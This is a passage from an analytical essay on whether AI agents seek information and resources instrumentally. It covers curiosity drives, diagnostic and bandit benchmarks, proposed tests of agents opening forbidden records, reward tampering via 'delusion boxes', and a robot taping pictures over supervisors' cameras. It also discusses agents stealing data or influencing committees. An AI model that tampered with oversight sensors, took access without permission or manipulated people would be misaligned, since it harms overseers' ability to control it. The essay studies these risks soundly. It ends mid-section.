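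The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Steunebrink and colleagues write that curiosity can serve the drives to save time and energy, so even in their design it is partly a means to other ends. They also allow for exploration mainly when the machine has no task or does not know how to do its task. Their case for a built-in drive is strongest for a machine that lacks the resources to work out what each observation might be worth. Yudkowsky and Soares's rough rules about oddities would also save that effort, but someone, or some training process, has to produce the rules first.

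The origin of an agent's curiosity therefore matters. Another commenter on the essay accepts that a superintelligent agent could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks how it would become superintelligent. Curiosity rewards are an effective way to train a system before it can plan well, so the commenter expects powerful systems to have curiosity drives by default. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that language models may end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did, and that early rewards for exploring might leave an AI with instincts of its own. They doubt that these would closely resemble human curiosity.

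Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. Their example of an AI that wants only titanium cubes gives a reason to doubt this. That AI refuses to change itself into something that values happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake could likewise refuse to replace its curiosity, because there would then be fewer discoveries. It would give up its curiosity only if curiosity were a habit or a tool rather than a final goal. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to agents that do not prefer to seek information in an emotional way.

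The evidence does not settle which kind of curiosity training will produce. A curiosity reward makes exploratory behaviour more likely, but a system can learn the behaviour without valuing what the designers rewarded. Dai and colleagues' best schedule removed the bonus before training ended, so any habit of varied reasoning that remained no longer increased the model's reward. The two-lever example offers one way to check, because an agent that understands its situation and still tries lever B on its last pull is not doing so for the payout.

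### The proposal for a maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be one that was maximally curious and sought the truth about the universe. In his view, such an AI would want to preserve humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

Orseau and colleagues' information-seeking agent avoids traps that would end its learning, and a similar agent might avoid destroying something it could never study again. People are complicated and keep producing new things to learn about, so a curious AI would have at least some reason to preserve them that an AI interested only in titanium cubes would lack.

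But the AI would compare people with everything else it could study using the same land, energy and matter. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* objects that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. It does not argue the point at length, but it is hard to see why the most informative use of the Earth would also be the one people want. A curious AI might keep detailed records of people, or a small population of them, and use the remaining resources for telescopes. It could also lose interest in people, just as Aslanides's information-seeker had no further use for the dispenser once it knew the dispenser's location.

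Even if the AI kept everyone alive, it might not treat them well. Observation alone often can't reveal causes, so an agent that wanted to understand people would have reason to experiment on them. In Russell's story, the system gives everyone tumours to look for a cure, but a maximally curious system would have a reason to run such trials even if nobody needed the results.

Curiosity rewards have already led an agent to seek out danger on a small scale. Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often began to jump back and forth over the skull and step between laser gates. They suggested that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has little experience of them. The agent risked only its own life in a game, but its reward included nothing that would have made it more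 careful with the lives of others.

The word "maximally" makes the proposal worse. An agent that explores only to serve other goals can stop when no likely result would change what it does, but one that values discovery above everything else would want more instruments and experiments as long as there was anything left to learn. It would also have reason to resist anyone who tried to limit its exploration.

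Seeking the truth is also different from telling it. An AI that only wanted to know things would have no reason to share them, so developers who want it to report its beliefs honestly would have to train for that separately. Honest reports would make the AI easier to supervise.

Steunebrink and colleagues want machines to be curious but do not expect curiosity to make them safe. In their design, a machine explores freely only while someone supervises it, for example by standing near a delicate robot's kill switch. It loses access to the outside world when the supervisor is away.

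## Whether present AI systems gather information when it pays

An AI system shows the ability to gather information if it picks useful questions and tests when told to investigate. It shows willingness if it gives up time, money or reward to find something out without being told to, and stops when the next observation would be worth less than what it would have to give up. The argument that gathering information helps achieve most goals predicts willingness, but most experiments measure ability.

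### Diagnosing a patient one test at a time

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

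In the simulation described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order a specific test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file, reveals only what the system asks for and refuses vague requests. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic one. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, which gave away that the test was not part of the real doctors' investigation. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

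MAI-DxO chooses its questions and tests by having one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after every finding. The second proposes up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth suggests cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, while the fifth checks the others' work for errors. The panel then agrees to ask a question, order a test or, if it is confident enough, give a diagnosis. This resembles choosing the observation with the highest expected gain per unit of cost, except that the model judges the gain in words instead of calculating it from a formula.

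In the simulation, a visit to the doctor costs $300, however many questions the system asks before it next orders tests. A language model translates each test order into standard American billing codes, and a program looks up the codes in a large US health system's 2023 price list. Questions therefore cost far less than scans. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and spent $3,431 to reach the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked about hand sanitizer first, confirmed the answer with a blood test and spent $795.

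DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, describes a similar case from the *Science* study. A patient had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach operation and a diet with almost no fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed it.

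Two cases are weak evidence, but the 2025 results show the same pattern across the whole set. Those results are older than the *Science* figures, and the physicians saw only 56 of the 304 cases and could not look anything up.

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
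| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison with physicians is weaker evidence about information gathering than it seems, because a system that knows more medicine will also learn more from the same test results. The Microsoft team compared its system with individual generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Comparing o3 with and without the panel is more informative, since the medical knowledge is the same. The panel with no budget limit spent 40% less than o3 alone and was slightly more accurate. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the two disagreed and thought that o3 alone ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases it was considering, but not the ones that would reduce its uncertainty most for the money.

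Running the model cost about $0.15 in computing per case, so the version of MAI-DxO with a budget of $2,396 per case in the table spent roughly 16,000 times as much on the patient as on computing. At those prices, it makes sense to reason at length before ordering anything. Better reasoning also made the tests more useful. GPT-4o spent more than this version of MAI-DxO and got far fewer cases right. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that much of the improvement in the *Science* study likewise came from better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best.

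All this is good evidence that the systems can gather information, but much weaker evidence that they would choose to, because every system was instructed to investigate. Even the short prompt for models working alone included the instruction to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis".

The benchmark also doesn't show whether the systems stop ordering tests at the right point. Going from the budgeted panel to several panels raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost an extra $4,788 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying for a treatable cancer but not for a condition that clears up by itself, and the benchmark doesn't account for the harm of a wrong diagnosis. It also contains no healthy patients, so it wouldn't reveal whether a system would order expensive scans for everyone with a headache. The cost figures also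 leave out pain, risk and waiting time.

A planned study at a Boston hospital may help with some of this. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will test how well the system sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms by urgency. Some of those patients will presumably have nothing seriously wrong, so the researchers should be able to see whether the system leaves out unnecessary tests.

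Older medical benchmarks also make it hard to separate skill at asking questions from medical knowledge. In *AgentClinic*, models could question a simulated patient or request measurements up to a total of 20 times before they had to give a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 62% of the time and Llama 2 4.5%, but a model with poor medical knowledge would score badly however well it chose its questions.

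### Bandit problems

Bandit problems (the earlier choice between two levers is a simple one) come closer to testing whether an agent is willing to gather information. The agent has a fixed number of tries on several levers or buttons with unknown chances of giving a reward, so every observation uses up a try.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave this problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without training them for it. The main version had five buttons and 100 tries. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time.

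An agent that tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward will often fail here. The best button gives no reward on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87. Both happen in 35% of runs. The best button's average is then zero and the other's stays above zero, so the agent never presses the best button again. A few more tries of each button at the start would make this much rarer.

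Most of the language models failed by abandoning the best button early and not returning to it. Only one set-up led to satisfactory exploration. It asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and gave it a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the rewards from each. When GPT-4 was given the same history as a plain list of tries, it did not explore reliably, even with step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that part of the problem was an inability to keep count.

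In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that a language model can work out which option to try and still usually not choose it. They told Google's small Gemma 2 models to use a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to any option the agent has rarely tried, to calculate each option's value, and to act on the results. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, reasoned correctly 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose the option with the best record so far 58% of the time and the option its own reasoning favoured only 21% of the time.

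Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made the models explore more. This fits the earlier finding that networks rewarded only for payouts can learn to try several levers before settling on one. A model's tendency to explore little may therefore be a habit learned from its training text, which developers can change, rather than a lasting feature of language models.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, an early 2025 paper by Lan Pan and colleagues, used a game in which players combine elements, such as water and earth, to discover new ones. Most language models found fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, found more. The other models mostly chose combinations they were uncertain about. People also favoured elements likely to lead to many further combinations, which is a kind of empowerment.

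Players of the game are told to discover as much as possible, so o1's result shows ability. The five-button bandit is a better test of willingness, because the agent is told to collect payouts and has to work out for itself that exploring would help. But all these models are old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models would do. A model that can write code could also just run a textbook algorithm on a bandit this simple.

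### Discovering a rule by experiment

In a harder kind of test, the model designs experiments to find a hidden rule. BoxingGym, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues released in January 2025, has ten simulated environments from fields such as psychology and ecology, including versions of the hidden-source and delayed-payment problems on which Hedman and colleagues tested Step-DAD. Because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the program that produces the results, they can calculate each experiment's expected information gain and tell whether the model chose a poor experiment or failed to learn from a good one.

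They also asked the model to explain its findings to a second model, which then had to make predictions from the explanation alone. GPT-4o struggled both to choose experiments and to work out the rule. Letting it build explicit statistical models of the results did not reliably help.

A model could pass such tests by recalling the rule from its training. NewtonBench, released by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues in October 2025, deals with this by altering the laws of physics. For example, gravity might weaken with an unfamiliar power of distance, so a model that gave Newton's law would be wrong. To find the altered law, the model has to set the inputs of a simulated system and read the outputs. The benchmark has 324 such tasks from 12 areas of physics.

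Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models. The best ones could discover laws, but their success fell steeply when the systems became more complicated or the measurements contained even a little noise. More surprisingly, a tool for running code helped weaker models but could make stronger ones worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that fitted the data they already had.

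Computing power often makes experiments more useful, but these models seem to have treated it as a replacement for experiments. They had experiments left and a tool they could have used to choose which to run, but they used the tool to refine a wrong answer instead. The task was to discover a law, so it mainly tests ability. Still, the models stopped early when more useful data was available, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that capable models will automatically gather as much information as their goals call for.

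### Asking before acting

Often the easiest way for an AI system to get missing information is to ask the person who set the task. *QuestBench* (2025), by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, consists of logic, planning and mathematics problems that each lack one fact. The model must choose the question whose answer would make the problem solvable. The leading models of the time did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40 to 50% of the time in logic and planning. Some could solve the complete version of a problem but not identify what was missing from the incomplete one.

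This again measures ability, because the models knew they were supposed to ask. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues came closer to testing willingness in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They took real bug reports, removed important details, and gave them to coding agents that could question a simulated user. Agents that asked got useful answers and fixed many more of the bugs. But the models were bad at telling which reports had something missing, so they could not be relied on to ask when, and only when, it mattered.

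The number of questions an agent asks can be misleading. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, studied conversations in which models could request further medical examinations before answering. The data covered 957 case reports, with at most five model responses per conversation. They point out that when a model stops depends on the simulator's replies and the rules of the exchange, as well as on the model. A model told that no relevant results exist might keep asking because it is persistent or because it has not yet learned anything, and counting its requests would not show which.

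A fairer measure would compare the same agent on pairs of tasks that are each missing a fact, where the fact would change what the agent should do in only one of them. An agent that gathers information when it is worth getting should ask in that task and go ahead without asking in the other. It should also ask less often as the answer becomes slower or more expensive to get. An agent that always asks would look very inquisitive on most of these benchmarks but would fail this test.

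### Finishing a task or seeking access

So far the agents have used only channels that someone gave them. The argument about convergent instrumental goals also predicts that agents will try to get new ones, perhaps including ones that nobody meant them to have. Suppose a coding agent cannot finish its task because it lacks a file, finds a password, and uses it to get the file. This behavior could come from an agent that seeks access to information, or from one that has simply learned to get past any obstacle to finishing a task. The second kind of agent would be just as persistent in dealing with a broken test or a full disk.

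To tell the two apart, an experimenter could offer access that does not help with the current task. Suppose the agent already has everything it needs for that task, but may spend five minutes reading other records that would save it two minutes on each later task. Reading them would reduce its total time if at least three more tasks follow. The experimenter tells the agent truthfully how many will follow, and scores it on total time.

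| What drives the agent | No later tasks | Ten later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of finishing the task at hand | Ignores the records | Ignores the records |
| Information valued as a means | Ignores the records | Reads the records |
| Information valued for its own sake | Reads the records | Reads the records |

The second column matters most. If an agent ignores the records when no task will follow, that is not evidence against the theory, because the information is then worthless to the agent. Present systems might likewise seek little extra access only because most of their tasks are short and separate. The same models could behave differently in a job that lasted months.

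A single task of this kind would still not show that the tendency is general. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with agents pursuing very different goals, such as saving money, writing a history or running a greenhouse, and with different kinds of access, including sensors and people as well as files. Ideally the task's wording would not hint that reading ahead is a good idea, because with such a hint the test would again measure whether the agent can follow instructions.

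The experiments with simulated patients, buttons, hidden laws and missing details do not make this comparison. They show that AI systems can often gather information well when that is their task, and that some earlier models failed to gather it even when they could work out that they should.

A further test could check whether an agent would take access without permission. It would put the useful records off limits and let the agent request access from a person who takes ten minutes to reply and usually says yes. With ten tasks left, the records would save 20 minutes and take five to read, so asking would still be worthwhile if the agent could keep working while it waited. An agent that wants the information but accepts limits would ask. One that opens the records without permission has treated avoiding a ten-minute delay, or a possible refusal, as more important than following its instructions.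 Varying the delay and the chance of refusal would show how large they must be before the agent breaks the rule.

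## What changes in the argument that AI agents will seek resources

An agent that opens forbidden records to save ten minutes has taken very little. The usual argument about resources concerns agents that could take a great deal:

1. More matter, energy and computing power would help an agent achieve almost any final goal.
2. A capable agent will therefore keep acquiring them as long as it gains more than it spends.
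3. Supplies are limited and people depend on them, so people lose what the agent takes.
4. A powerful enough agent gains more by taking these things than by trading for them.
5. So a powerful enough agent will come into conflict with people, unless its goals give it a strong reason not to.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares defend the third step against Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. A square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on an average square metre hold roughly a hundred million joules. An agent with plenty of energy elsewhere would still gain by taking this energy, as long as doing so used less than it yielded. The fourth step comes from their reply to Mark Waser, who argued that cooperation is a convergent instrumental goal. In their model, an agent trades only when trade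 yields more than force, so they accept Waser's point only for machines that are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

When an agent lacks facts rather than resources, almost any goal still favours getting some information, but the formal results give no reason to expect agents with different goals to want the same information. An agent is also more likely to stop seeking information than to stop seeking resources. More evidence on a question is no use once the agent has settled it, whereas an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel.

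People do not always lose what the agent gains. If it copies a database, the owner still has the original. Force also works less well for getting information than for taking physical resources. A doctor or a witness can lie to someone who threatens them, while a power station produces the same electricity for whoever controls it.

The revised argument is therefore narrower. A capable agent that lacks facts will seek the observation channels and experiments that matter to its goal. It will conflict with people when it cannot share an instrument with them, when they want to keep a fact private, or when they would refuse to take part in an experiment. These conflicts may be fewer than those over energy and land, but they concern things that people guard closely, such as their bodies and secrets.

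### Processors, facts and instruments

It helps to separate two kinds of "access to information": having facts, such as those in a spreadsheet, and having the means of getting new ones, such as a laboratory mouse.

| | Computing power | Facts | Instruments and test subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness across goals | The same processor can work on almost any problem | Different goals need different facts | A camera serves many goals, a particle detector few |
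| Does one user's gain mean another's loss? | Yes | Not usually, though a secret can lose its value when others learn it | Yes |
| Can the agent store it? | It can keep processors but not unused hours | Yes, but facts about a changing world go out of date | It can keep instruments but not unused hours |
| How fast do returns fall? | They fall on one question, but the agent can move to another | A second copy is worth nothing | They can rise at first, then fall as results settle the question |
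| Who holds the supply? | Many sellers of roughly interchangeable machines | Sometimes only one person or organisation | Laboratories, hospitals, governments and the subjects themselves |

Copying something does not always protect the original. In a toy universe that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe, an agent gets energy by burning ordered bits, which permanently disorders them. It burns nearly every bit in a region it does not care about. This agent already knows everything, so it has no reason to read a bit before burning it. An agent that had to learn would read the bit first, but might then burn it anyway. Similarly, an agent could scan a forest and then clear it for fuel. It would have reason to keep the forest only if the scan might have missed something it would later need.

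Timing matters more for observations than for processors. An agent that needs more computing power next year can usually buy it then, but it cannot go back and record an eclipse it missed. DeBardeleben (2026) notes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that scientists cannot make some observations later if they miss them the first time. Since recordings cost little to store, an agent that does not yet know which facts it will need has reason to record widely and early, and this could lead it to record people.

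DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that if machines did nearly all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people, there would be a "scarcity inversion". Hypotheses, software and analysis would become plentiful, while experiments, well-supported conclusions and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions would stay scarce. An agent could easily get another hypothesis but might wait months for time on an instrument. Some of the information it needed would exist only in places such as the classified records of nuclear weapons laboratories.

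### When more computing power stops helping

A simple formula shows how a shortage of data changes what an agent should want. Let C be its computing power, D its data and Y the output it gets from them:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/D)

If C and D are both 1, output is 1. Ten times the computing power raises output only to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82, and no amount of computing power can raise it past 2, because 0.5/D stays at 0.5. For comparison, suppose the two inputs can easily replace each other, so that Y = 0.5C + 0.5D.

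| C | D | Output if each input needs the other | Output if they substitute easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an agent has computing power C = 10 and data D = 1. If each input is of little use without the other, doubling C raises output by 5%, while doubling D raises it by 83%. If one can easily replace the other, the increases are 91% and 9%. So how easily one input replaces the other might determine whether the agent ignores processors or laboratories.

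Prices also affect which resources an agent should seek. Suppose a unit of computing power used to cost the same as a unit of data and now costs a hundredth as much. If computing can easily replace data, the agent should spend its whole budget on computing. If each input needs the other, it should buy ten units of computing for every unit of data. Cheaper computing then raises the share of its budget spent on data, and therefore on access to the world, from 50% to 91%. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro calls the general rule the "resource balance principle". An agent should shift resources between its parts until a little more would be equally useful in each. Omohundro applies this to hardware for sense organs as well as to computation.

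Economists use the same kind of formula to study how far AI could speed up growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links". In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only because machines take over the last weak links.

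Their weak links are tasks that people do, which need not involve gathering data. They estimate that the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken on new tasks. Still, by analogy, an agent that already thinks quickly but lacks facts may gain more from learning to run a laboratory than from thinking even faster.

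The contrast is less clear in AI research, where experiments consist largely of training models on computers, so computing power also gives an agent the means to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. The paper treats people, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks, and shows how a burst of progress can stall when AI improves only one of two necessary parts of a system. The formula in that example, 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, has the same form as the one for C and D.

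Nobody yet knows how well the inputs substitute for each other in practice. Cunningham and colleagues describe the main attempt to measure this for researchers and experimental computing as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back AI progress, but does not model this. Substitution must also vary between decisions, since it is fairly easy in chess but probably much harder in testing a new drug.

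### What dependence on people would lead an agent to do

The hopeful view is that an agent that needs experiments is slower, easier to watch and more willing to trade. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40, the people in charge choose six to make, and only two fit the instrument's schedule. DeBardeleben wants the agent to state in each request what it is unsure of and how either result would change its plans, so even an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour would have to stop and explain itself.

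Such requests could also reveal what an agent wants. Different goals require different facts, so a request for a sample of a particular virus reveals much more about the agent's aims than an order for processors does. The agent could hide its purpose by spreading requests across several laboratories or giving a plausible reason for each, but it would have to keep the deception consistent.

Information is easier to trade than resources the seller must give up, because the seller can keep a copy. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes markets for scientific data and for untested AI-generated hypotheses and experimental designs. An agent that can buy what it needs at a fair price has less reason to steal, and people who hold something the agent cannot get elsewhere have some power over it.

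The same facts also give reason to worry. Information is easier to steal secretly than hardware, because a company will notice missing processors but may never notice that its files have been copied. If a committee decides who may use an instrument, an agent has reason to influence the committee. It might do better to influence the rule that ranks requests, because, as DeBardeleben points out, such a rule can shape an entire research programme. An agent that needs to predict what people will do has reason to watch them, and one that relies on sensors has reason to control the networks and power supplies those sensors use.

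An agent that needs information still needs physical resources, and may seek them in order to learn, because telescopes, reactors and laboratories take up land, matter and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI told to cure cancer that might kidnap people as test subjects, or build so many robotic laboratories that they crowd out other life. The laboratories would also make the agent much less dependent on people, and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model it would then have little reason to keep trading with them.

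An agent's dependence on data and experiments may also slow useful work more than it slows harm. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because damage to one link can do great harm. Someone using an AI that excels at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI could run a whole economy. An agent that lacks the data to cure a disease may still know enough to break into a laboratory that studies the disease.

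How far an agent would go to gather information depends on what else it values. Thorstad accepts that training can give systems unintended goals, and describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. When placed where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. An agent trained on tasks where more data always helped might likewise collect data for its own sake. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on most of human knowledge would make such crude mistakes, and thinks no known example comes close to a failure that would threaten humanity.

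The two readings apply at different levels of power. Taking over the Earth's energy supply requires an agent much stronger than everyone who would resist it, but copying files or misleading a committee does not. An agent that still depends on people may therefore trade openly for some information and steal the rest. People who want it to trade have to make information harder to steal and easier to request.

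### How checking can use up everything

Bostrom's agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips shows how a small goal could create an unlimited demand for observation. Suppose that after making them, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance it has made a mistake. Each check has a 90% chance of finding the mistake if there is one, independently of earlier checks, and the agent then corrects it. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the next by 0.09 and the one after that by 0.009, and the gains never reach zero.

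Repeating a check is not enough if every repetition shares the same weakness, such as a camera flaw that always hides the same bent paperclip. The agent would then need a different kind of instrument, a way to test that instrument, and perhaps a way to test its own memory of the results. Bostrom also expects mature technology to let an agent acquire more resources with very little effort, so the agent might keep expanding even as the benefits fall rapidly.

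But very small drawbacks could stop the repeated checking. If each check had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the batch, or of provoking people into shutting the agent down before it finished, the third check would no longer be worthwhile. A little concern for other people would have the same effect. Thorstad argues that for an agent to disempower humanity, it must either care far too little about that harm or value its own goal so highly that the goal outweighs it. The millionth check of 32 paperclips could hardly outweigh any harm to people, so the example only works if the agent has almost no other values.

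Designers could tell the agent to stop once it is 99.99% sure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss a similar idea, Herbert Simon's 1956 proposal that an agent should accept any plan that is good enough. They are not confident this would be safe, because building a second powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit would also be good enough.

### Agents that falsify their own sensors

The paperclip agent wants accurate sensors because it cares how many paperclips there are. An agent that cares only about what its sensors report could satisfy its goal by altering those reports, without making any paperclips. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to change any information that passes through it.

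A reinforcement learner whose reward arrives with its observations can set the box to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to having such a box, and r its average reward without using it. Programming the box earns at least p on average. Leaving it alone earns at most p × r + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once

p > 1 / (2 − r)

If it normally earns half the maximum reward, it only has to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

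Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent that wants to observe a particular goal would show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success, and one that wants to predict correctly would give itself observations that are easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from a report it wrote itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these are arguments, not complete proofs.

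An agent with a delusion box might still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can change the agent's program. In a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent should act just like an agent that wants only to survive, because it will receive full reward forever unless something alters its program. It can falsify its reward and leave its other observations intact, so it can still watch for threats. A goal-seeking agent might try to make itself safe before relying on the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. So even an agent that deceives itself about its reward may want accurate information about anyone who could switch it off.

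*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a simpler example. A robot earns reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. If the robot also uses that camera to find its way, it has some reason not to add the pictures, because they block its view. Giving the reward system a separate camera may look like a sensible precaution, but it can make cheating more attractive because the robot can cover that camera and still see.

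As one remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. A robot that has taped up a picture of a diamond knows it is only a picture, so it gets no reward for it. This works only if the reward system interprets the robot's beliefs correctly and the robot can sometimes see whether it has really finished the task.

A robot that wants real diamonds has reason to keep its camera lens clean and to stop others from tampering with it, much as Omohundro expected agents to protect the systems that measure their utility. But that reason doesn't extend to a separate camera that people use to supervise the robot. If those people would stop it from taking their diamonds, the robot still has reason to tape a picture over their camera.

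## Where access to the physical world limits capable AI

An agent that doesn't tamper with its sensors and wants only accurate facts may still have to wait for them. For example, spring wheat takes about four months to grow from seed to harvest, so an agent testing new varieties has to wait that long however well it thinks. A second greenhouse would let it test twice as many varieties, but the harvest would come no sooner. More greenhouses wouldn't help if the law forbade planting the seed.

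Experiments are limited by duration (how long one takes), capacity (how many can run at once) and permission (who may run them). People often confuse these limits, which all vary a great deal between fields.

### Mathematics and machine-learning research

Mathematics needs no new observations, so it shows how fast AI can advance when nothing outside the computer slows it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem for which Minsky's imaginary machine took over the Earth's resources. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the work that starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. In July, forecasters expected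 a proof in the 2040s.

Checking the proof is the nearest thing to an experiment here. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in under four. Anyone with a large enough computer could download the files and repeat the test without asking permission, and dozens of people compiled the code. The day after the release, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

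People are taking longer to understand the argument. A written version came to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits to not having mastered much of the surrounding mathematics yet.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of several such cases. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published 722 manuscripts of results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians also keep a table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of limits on how many links each point may have and how many steps may separate any two points. From the start of 2026 to 7 October, people replaced 192 records across 80 of these entries. DeBardeleben cautions that the table's history is incomplete and does not prove that AI caused the increase in new records.

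Machine-learning experiments run on computers, so researchers in this field need computing power for experimental access. A small test may take minutes, but the largest training runs take months. According to OpenAI figures cited by DeBardeleben, by mid-August 2026 the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record, though extra computing power may explain part of the increase.

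Someone still has to decide who gets the processors. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Ten of them raised the conflict between using scarce computing power for a company's own research and for serving customers. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, an AI company has a strong reason to keep its processors for research, and an outside agent might be unable to get them at the usual price.

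Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers AI systems that each build a better successor, and calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. Ord shows that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date, as some models predict, only if the generation time quickly shrinks towards zero. A minimum generation time would rule this out, but it would not make the process slow or safe. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, but 12 tenfold improvements would still multiply capability a trillion times.

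### What automated laboratories have done

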